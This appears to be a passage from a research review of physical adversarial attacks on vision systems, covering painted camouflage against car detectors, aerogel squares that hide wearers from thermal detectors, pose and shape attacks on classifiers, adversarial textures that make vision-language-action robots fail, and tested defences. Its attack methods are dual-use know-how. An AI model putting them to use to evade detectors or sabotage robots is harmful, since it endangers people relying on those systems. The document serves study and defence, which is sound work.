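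In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from Liu's in 2018) painted a whole simulated car with one pattern optimised against four detectors at once: YOLOv3, the convolutional ConvNeXt, and the transformer-based Swin-T and ViTDet. Cameras surrounded the car at distances of 5 to 40 metres, under four kinds of daylight. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

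The attack succeeded in 76.8% of cases on the four detectors used in the optimisation. The rates were 82.1% on a group of convolutional detectors and 80.0% on a group of transformer-based ones, and these groups apparently contain the detectors not used in the optimisation. The main tests did not require the camouflage to be inconspicuous. For the physical test, the researchers put the camouflage on a scaled-down vehicle and showed pictures in which the detectors' confidence drops.

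Liu and colleagues use a different viewpoint at each step of their attack and freeze every part of the car's pattern that the camera can't see. Otherwise, the smoothness penalty would keep acting on the hidden parts and gradually erase the pattern that earlier steps created there. Without freezing, the success rate on the four training detectors drops from 76.8% to 66.6%. A Laplacian loss would smooth away dents on the far side of a mesh in the same way, so freezing hidden parts might also help a shape attack that trains on random viewpoints.

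In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked robots controlled by vision-language-action models by repainting the object that the robot had to handle. These models take camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm. The researchers' simulator gives no gradients for surface colour, so they drew the object in the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast, with the same camera, pose and light, and pasted it into the simulator's picture.

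| Surface of the object | OpenVLA: failed tasks | π0.5: failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 24.1% | 2.8% |
| Random noise | 31.1% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial texture | 88.1% | 69.3% |

The row with random noise shows that an unfamiliar surface alone causes only a small part of the failures.

Chen and colleagues compared their textures with flat patches, which an attacker adds to the scene like stickers. In simulation, the patch made every task fail at first, but the failure rate fell to 67.4% when the researchers varied the camera angle and to 63.4% when they turned the object. With the texture, the rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1% across these changes and shifts of the object's position. With a real robot arm and printed objects, the texture caused failures in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials. The patch caused failures in 40.8% to 50.8%, or 49.8% to 56.6% when its optimisation included random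 changes of view and light. The rates for the real arm are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 trials each. With that many trials, the texture's lead of at least 10 points is very unlikely to be chance.

These patterns can be far more visible than those in *MeshAdv*. Chen and colleagues limited the change in any colour value to 16, 32 or 64 grey levels. The larger limits caused more failures, but the textures still increased failures substantially at 16. Even that limit is several times the average colour change in *MeshAdv*, though an upper limit and an average are not the same measure.

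In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, researchers placed squares of aerogel, an insulating material, inside clothing. The squares look dark to a thermal camera, but the clothing looks normal from the outside. The wearer evaded the detector YOLOv9 in 80.11% of cases indoors and 76.85% outdoors. Randomly placed squares succeeded in 26.53% and 23.03% of cases, so optimising the layout added about 54 points in both settings. According to the paper, flat patches usually work only within about 50 degrees to either side, while patterns designed on a 3D model can work from all 360 degrees.

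### Turning an object without altering it

A pose attack changes an object's position and rotation but leaves its shape and surface alone. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, and rendered them in random positions and at random angles. Their main target was Inception-v3. They searched for poses that fooled it without using gradients, by drawing new values for the three angles and three coordinates.

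The network labelled 83.23% of upright renderings correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. Over all random poses, however, the median object received the correct label in only 3.09% of pictures. This error rate of 97% is easy to misread, because a camera on a road would rarely see many of these poses. Some show a bus upside down, and others place it so far away that it covers little of the picture. The correct answers were concentrated at short distances.

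The more relevant test for a shape attack starts from a pose that the network classifies correctly and turns the object slightly. Alcorn and colleagues report that a change as small as 10.31 degrees in yaw, 8.02 degrees in pitch or 9.17 degrees in roll could cause an error. However, their starting poses were ones that the network had classified correctly in the random search, and many may already have been unusual views that it barely recognised. Ordinary upright views would probably need larger turns to cause an error.

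The network assigned random poses of the 30 objects to 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and it gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence. An attacker can thus get many labels from one unaltered object, but a particular label may not be among them. Lighting had little effect. The accuracy for the median object differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark scenes.

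These errors seem to carry over to other networks. Of the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled, AlexNet also mislabelled 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%. But if those networks get about 97% of all random poses wrong, most of this overlap would occur by chance. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses. Its rate may be lower because COCO has only 80 broad categories, so the detector doesn't have to tell a fire truck from a tow truck.

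Pose changes move vertices much farther than the attacks in *MeshAdv* do. On a mesh that spans −1 to 1, a turn of 10 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.17, or 87 times Liu's cap of 0.002. For the 10,000-vertex mesh from earlier examples, the Laplacian loss of such a turn is about 0.65, roughly 3,600 times the average for DenseNet. The penalty in *MeshAdv* therefore almost rules out turning the object, even though a person would see exactly the same shape.

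Shifting the whole object sideways does not increase that penalty, so a shape attack could in principle include a small change of position. The heatmaps in *MeshAdv* suggest that such shifts contributed little to the attacks. A large shift would move all vertices equally, but the maps show displacement concentrated in certain regions.

There is also more real-world evidence that image classifiers fail on changed poses than on changed shapes. Alcorn and colleagues found photographs on the internet, such as ones of overturned vehicles, that Inception-v3 mislabelled even though nobody had designed the scenes to fool a network. They reproduced the poses with their 3D models.

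### Poses that confuse vision-language models

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, looked for confusing poses for vision-language models, and they needed only one photograph of each object. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A program cuts the object out of the photograph, and an image generator fills the gap in the background.
2. A reconstruction network estimates the object's 3D form from this one view, then renders it with a new rotation, position and size.
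3. Another image generator blends the object back into the background and adds shadows.
4. An optimiser compares the scores of a batch of such pictures and draws the next batch from poses near the best ones.

The search adjusts six numbers and needs no gradients. Its main score is −log p, where p is the probability that an image encoder and a text encoder assign to the correct description. A separate network, trained on 120,000 rated examples, rates how natural each picture looks. The formula as printed would reward unnatural pictures, because it maximises a term with a minus sign in front of the naturalness rating. This is presumably a typo, like the missing minus sign in *MeshAdv*.

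On the resulting pictures, OpenCLIP's and BLIP-2's recognition performance fell by 65% to 80%. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, performed almost 50% worse at describing pictures and answering questions about them. The attacker has no access to GPT-4o's encoders, so these errors must have transferred from other models.

The use of image generators makes the result harder to interpret, because the reconstruction network has to generate the side of the object that the photograph does not show, and a badly generated side could cause an error by itself. Ruan and colleagues try to prevent this by using the naturalness score and by searching for a range of harmful poses instead of a single picture that may cause an error by chance. They also reproduced such poses with physical objects. A useful baseline would send each object through the same four steps but return it to its original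 pose.

MM3DTBench is a set of questions, built from the hardest pictures, that tests how well vision-language models cope with unusual poses. The results suggest that newer models are still sensitive to an object's pose. The benchmark does not test whether the same models would fail on an object in a normal pose whose surface is tilted by a few tenths of a degree.

### The four kinds of attack side by side

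The success rates in this table come from different networks and count different things as success, so they do not rank the attacks:

| | Pixels | Surface colour | Pose | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access in the main tests | The image file, and gradients through the network | Gradients through renderer and network | Outputs only | Gradients through renderer and network |
| Success | 99.6% to 100%, any wrong label (Zeng and colleagues) | 99.8% to 100%, chosen label, one view (Xiao and colleagues) | About 97% of random poses mislabelled (Alcorn and colleagues) | 99.8% to 100%, chosen label, one view (Xiao and colleagues) |
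| Visibility | Less than one grey level on average | Roughly 2 to 4 grey levels in *MeshAdv*; up to 64 in *Tex3D* | Obvious, but the object looks untouched | Slight in renderings; dents may show under low light |
| New viewpoint | Not applicable, since the change belongs to one picture | High when the attacker trains on many views | Most random poses fail | 28% to 79% for nearby views; 0.6% to 3.6% in Liu's 2018 test |
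| Physical evidence | Photographs of printed pictures | A printed turtle; robot tasks with 67% failures (Chen and colleagues) | Ordinary photographs of unusual poses | A cube against LiDAR and a small cone against camera and LiDAR, both with much larger changes |

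## Why the networks fail, and what defences have been tested

Tilting the surface of a grey aeroplane by a few tenths of a degree can make DenseNet label it "bicycle". One possible explanation is that bending the surface works like a pixel attack, slightly changing the brightness of thousands of pixels in a coordinated way while leaving the outline nearly the same. Another is that the networks judge objects more by small surface details than by overall form. Both may be true, but they lead to different expectations about which networks and defences would resist a shape attack.

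### Faint changes that add up

A network's score for "bicycle" depends on all the pixels together, so changes too faint to see can add up to a large effect. Suppose an attacker can brighten or darken 5,000 small areas of the surface by the same faint amount, and each area affects the score equally. All 5,000 effects add up if the attacker picks the helpful direction for every area, but with random directions most of them cancel, and the typical total is only √5,000, or about 71, times the effect of one area. Coordinated dents are therefore about 70 times as effective as random dents of the same size. Real networks don't respond equally to every area, but this cancellation is probably the main reason random dents do so much less than optimised ones.

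Zeng and colleagues in effect tested shading alone. Their attack altered normal maps, so it could not move the object's outline, yet it still usually produced a wrong label. An attack can therefore cause an error without changing the outline. The test does not show whether shading is enough to produce a label of the attacker's choice on a solid object, because a normal map can hold shading that no solid object would have.

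The Mitsuba test by Xiao and colleagues also supports this explanation. The altered meshes had the same shape in both renderers, but the network hardly ever gave the chosen label after the renderer was changed. If the aeroplane's shape had caused the network to label it a bicycle, a few shadows should not have mattered so much.

This account can be true even if networks use form, because a network that gave great weight to an object's whole outline could still add up thousands of faint changes on its surface.

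### Texture, local shape and overall form

The idea that networks neglect overall form became well known through *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Its experiment used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and convolutional networks (CNNs) sorted the pictures into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, 31.2%. DenseNet-121 gave results similar to those of the other networks.

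The networks' reliance on texture seems to come from the training photographs. A variant of ResNet-50 that can only use 9 × 9 pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, so a network can get far on ImageNet without learning overall shapes. Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless as a clue by repainting the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures went by shape 81% of the time.

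"Texture" here means any pattern in the picture whose statistics are the same throughout an area. A plain grey mesh has no painted texture, but a fine ripple in its surface appears as a pattern of lighter and darker spots. An attack that changes only the mesh's shape can therefore add misleading texture.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the earlier conclusion about texture. They point out that the "textures" in the conflict pictures also contained colours and parts of outlines. The texture often also filled the background, which gave it more space than the shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

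Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs:

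| | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the larger pieces measure about 75 pixels and the smaller ones about 37. ResNet-50 with basic training performs fairly well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones. This suggests that it relies on features a few dozen pixels across, such as a wheel or an ear, which Burgert and colleagues call local shape.

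The two kinds of information were not reduced equally, so their data don't show that local shape matters more to this network than texture. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 pieces left only about 18% of the edge structure. The smaller pieces also create more false edges. Comparing people with networks within one column is fairer, and shuffling small pieces reduces the older ResNet-50's performance much more than people's.

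The two studies agree that older networks depend more than people do on features within small areas, whether these are called texture or local shape. This may partly explain why DenseNet and Inception-v3, which date from the same period, fail on altered meshes. But neither study tested an attack on a mesh, and a network that relies on local features isn't necessarily easy to fool with faint shading.

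The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and differ only in training, so comparing them is a good test of whether reliance on local features makes shape attacks easy. If it does, the version with modern training should need a much rougher surface before it gives the attacker's label.

There is some reason to doubt that it would. In the table above, Swin relies on shape almost as people do, but Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, fooled an undefended Swin classifier with painted patches in 94% to 100% of attempts when they had its gradients. The patches were large and obvious, so the result is little evidence about faint dents, but it does show that such a network can still be easy to attack.

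### An experiment with two sets of vertices

The renderer in *MeshAdv* uses the positions of the vertices twice, once for the brightness of each triangle and once to work out which pixels it covers. An experimenter could supply different positions for the two calculations, with V for the original mesh and V′ for the adversarial one:

| Positions used for brightness | Positions used for drawing | Result |
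|---|---|---|
| V | V | The original picture |
| V′ | V | New shading, old outline |
| V | V′ | Old shading, new outline |
| V′ | V′ | The complete attack |

This test can reuse the meshes from the main tests on DenseNet and Inception-v3, without new optimisation. If the network still outputs "bicycle" with the new shading and old outline, but not with the old shading and new outline, then the shading causes the misclassification. The experimenter could then optimise each mixed version separately to find out whether changing the outline alone could also fool the network.

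All four pictures are necessary because the effects may not be additive. Zeng and colleagues split some of their Blender attacks into changes of light, colour, position and rotation, and tried every combination. In one picture, the effects of colour and rotation were nearly additive. In another, rotation alone did little, but adding it to a colour change caused a further drop of 26%, presumably in the network's confidence in the true label.

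Separating shading from outline would still not show whether networks fail because they rely on local detail. An experimenter could test this by restricting the dents to one size at a time, such as ripples a few pixels wide and then bulges more than 40 pixels wide. If the ripples fooled ResNet-50 with much fainter shading than the bulges needed, and the version trained on repainted photographs resisted those ripples, this would be good evidence that local detail matters. If both versions failed equally at every size, the combined effect of many faint changes would be enough to explain the failures.

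### Does a changed shape defeat defences that rely on shape?

Xiao and colleagues motivate their method partly by its effect on defences. Painted patterns and stickers, they argue, might be defended against "because 3D shape features are intact". A shape attack would take this possibility away. The argument rests on three premises:

- A defence can recover an object's shape in spite of misleading paint.
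- The recovered shape is enough to identify the object.
- A shape attack damages the recovered shape so much that the defence fails.

*MeshAdv* does not test a defence. People almost always recognised the altered models, which indirectly supports the second premise but counts against the third. If people can still recognise the aeroplane by its shape, the shape still contains the information needed to recognise it. A system that measured the surface to within 1% of the object's length would record almost the same shape before and after the attack.

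Results with laser scanners are mixed. A network that classifies point clouds still recognised Tu's altered objects, but networks that read laser measurements missed Cao's reshaped cones. So the third premise can hold for a network that takes measured geometry as input, but the evidence comes from changes far larger than those that fooled DenseNet.

Xiao and colleagues argue more convincingly that a pattern on an otherwise plain surface is easier to detect. Several defences search a picture for a suspicious patch and blank it out. A smooth dent has no border or strange colours, so they may find nothing to remove. *MeshAdv* does not test this either. Securing the camera, which the paper mentions as a defence against edited pixels, would not help, because the altered object is in front of the camera.

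### Training on altered renderings

A common defence is to generate adversarial examples and train the network on them with the correct labels. Liu and colleagues, in their 2018 study, did this with light. They trained a network called WideResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and then repeated the training with 100 added renderings under either random or adversarial light. For the test, they photographed oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them:

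| Training pictures | Accuracy on 500 photographs of oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 renderings under random light | 40.4% |
| With 100 renderings under adversarial light | 65.8% |

These figures are averages over five trained networks. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 pictures was about 77% in all three cases, so adding the renderings did not noticeably reduce it.

Adding renderings with random light gained 35.8 percentage points, more than half of the total improvement, and choosing the light adversarially gained another 25.4. However, all the test photographs showed oranges. A network that had become more likely to output "orange" would do well on them, and its accuracy over 100 categories might hardly change. Photographs of apples and lamps under the same projector would have revealed such a shift.

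Liu and colleagues did not choose the projected patterns to fool the trained networks, so they did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Their test also gives no direct evidence about shape changes, because only the light on the objects changed.

Training on deformed meshes would follow the same principle. In its usual mathematical form, the training looks for network weights θ that solve

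minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ΔV of E(g(R(V + ΔV; P, L); θ), y) ]

Here ΔV is a change of the vertex positions within some limit, y is the correct label, and E measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner maximum is a shape attack, which training has to repeat throughout because the network keeps changing. Liu's short attack might keep the amount of computation manageable, but the search in *MeshAdv* needs at least 500 times as many steps, so training with it would take a great deal of computation.

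The limit on the vertex displacements ΔV during training would determine which shape changes the network learns to resist. A cap on how far each vertex can move allows very different changes from a limit on the Laplacian loss, so a network trained under one may remain easy to fool under the other. A fair test would therefore run a new attack on the trained network and include shapes outside the limit used in training.

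Liu and colleagues suggest training on pedestrians in different poses and lighting, and with deformed clothing, as future work. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their maps of displaced vertices could help make mesh-trained networks more robust. Neither paper tests its suggestion.

### Re-rendering the picture

Zeng and colleagues propose a defence that re-renders the suspicious picture I′ and leaves the network unchanged. The defender looks for the 3D scene X whose rendering R(X) is closest to I′, minimising ‖I′ − R(X)‖, and the network then classifies R(X) instead of I′. The rendering should lack the speckle that a pixel attack adds, and in the test, AlexNet usually gave the true label again.

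That result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers describe the search as almost unchanged from their attacks, which start from the original scene. If this search also started there, its first rendering already had the correct label. The difference between the rendering and the attacked picture hardly fell, so the search probably stayed close to its starting point, in which case it would recover the true label almost automatically. A real defender has only the attacked picture and has to estimate the whole scene from it.

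A more basic problem with re-rendering is that it would work worse against shape attacks as the search improved. The picture I′ is a rendering of a possible object, the dented aeroplane, so a perfect search would find the dents, reproduce the picture exactly and pass the attack on to the network. A poor search might miss the dents and restore the correct label by accident.

The defender could prevent this by restricting the search to smooth surfaces or to undented models. Zeng and colleagues don't test either restriction, and their experiment doesn't include an attacker who knows about the re-rendering. Such an attacker would choose changes that the renderer can reproduce.

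### Matching the picture to stored 3D models

A recognition system could go further and do without a classifier. It would store a 3D model for each category, adjust each model's pose and light until its rendering fits the picture, and answer with the category that fits best:

answer = the category y with the smallest value of ‖I − R(S_y; P, L)‖², after choosing the best P and L for each y

Some arithmetic suggests why this might resist the shape attacks in *MeshAdv*. If an object covers 31,000 pixels and an attack changes each by 0.4 grey levels, the squared error of the correct model rises by 31,000 × 0.4², or about 5,000. A single pixel at the outline that should be black but is 200 levels bright adds 40,000, eight times as much. A bicycle model can't match the outline of an aeroplane, so it would have thousands of such errors. To make "bicycle" the best fit, the attacker would have to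 change the aeroplane until it looked like a bicycle.

The estimate assumes that the stored model is the same aeroplane as the one in the picture. Real aeroplanes vary, and the outlines of two types can easily differ by hundreds of pixels. A designer could let the stored models bend, or compare features computed by a neural network instead of raw pixels. But bending would make some attacks easier, and a feature network can itself be sensitive to faint shading. A convincing test would let the attacker compute gradients through the whole fitting procedure, including the estimates of pose and light.

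### Looking from more than one position

A moving camera is an obvious defence against a shape that works from only a few viewpoints. How much it helps depends on how often the attack succeeds in each new view. Suppose a system takes five pictures from new angles and gives the label that appears in most of them. If the attacker's label appears in 28% of such pictures, as it did for Xiao's shapes trained on five views over the widest range, it wins the majority about 14% of the time. If it appears in 79%, as it did for 15 training views over the narrowest range, it wins about 93% of the time. Voting then makes things worse. (Both figures assume that the pictures are independent, which neighbouring views are not.)

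Yang and colleagues developed REIN-EAD, a system that chooses its own viewpoints. One part combines the current picture with information from earlier ones and gives a label. Another part chooses where to move the camera next to reduce uncertainty about the label. The system learns these movements by trial and error, with rewards that favour views leading to a correct and confident answer.

The researchers tested it on scanned objects in 176 categories. The camera could move up to 90 degrees to either side and from level to straight overhead. One of the attacks is called "MeshAdv" after the method of Xiao and colleagues, but it changed only the surface colour. It painted a patch that covered 20% of the object's bounding box in the front view, optimised the patch over many viewpoints, and left the vertices in place. The following table compares REIN-EAD with some of the other defences:

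| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Success of "MeshAdv" patch | Success of attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.17% | 96.19% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 83.22% | 94.76% | 100% |
| DIFFender (uses an image generator to remove patches) | 80.20% | 61.40% | 45.08% |
| PatchZero (finds and blanks patches), trained on attacks | 88.00% | 7.53% | 80.65% |
| DOA (trains the classifier on attacks) | 87.33% | 7.30% | 59.75% |
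| REIN-EAD | 88.93% | 4.34% | 28.96% |

PatchZero shows how misleading a test can be if the attacker ignores the defence. It looks almost as good as REIN-EAD in the third column, but an attacker who takes PatchZero into account succeeds four times out of five. REIN-EAD resisted this kind of attacker best, although the attack's success rate still rose almost sevenfold.

Stronger attacks may exist. The attack adapted to DIFFender did worse than the ordinary one, so it was not the best possible, since an informed attacker could always use the ordinary one. Against REIN-EAD, the attacker optimised the patch for camera positions spread evenly over the whole range, without following the gradients through the system's actual movements. Yang and colleagues did run the attack through the complete path for an earlier version of the system, in tests on face recognition, but they give no such result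 for REIN-EAD.

In the face tests, moving the camera at random was enough on its own to counter an attack optimised for a single picture, cutting its success rate from 100% to 4.17%. An attack optimised for many viewpoints still succeeded 76.77% of the time, and only the full system reduced that to 7.37%. A mesh altered for one known camera, as in the main tests of *MeshAdv*, would probably fail against a camera that moved at random. A shape optimised over a range of views could be harder to stop, and REIN-EAD was trained on painted patches, so its defence may not work against dents.

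The system must also be free to move. A robot can move around a chair, but a car that approaches a cone along its lane, as in Cao's tests, has nearly the same view of it until it is close. In the driving simulator CARLA, Yang and colleagues let the camera move up to 60 degrees to either side of a painted vehicle, which raised the detector's average precision under one attack from 28.47 to 82.82. A car on the road could rarely view an obstacle from such a wide range of angles before it had to brake.
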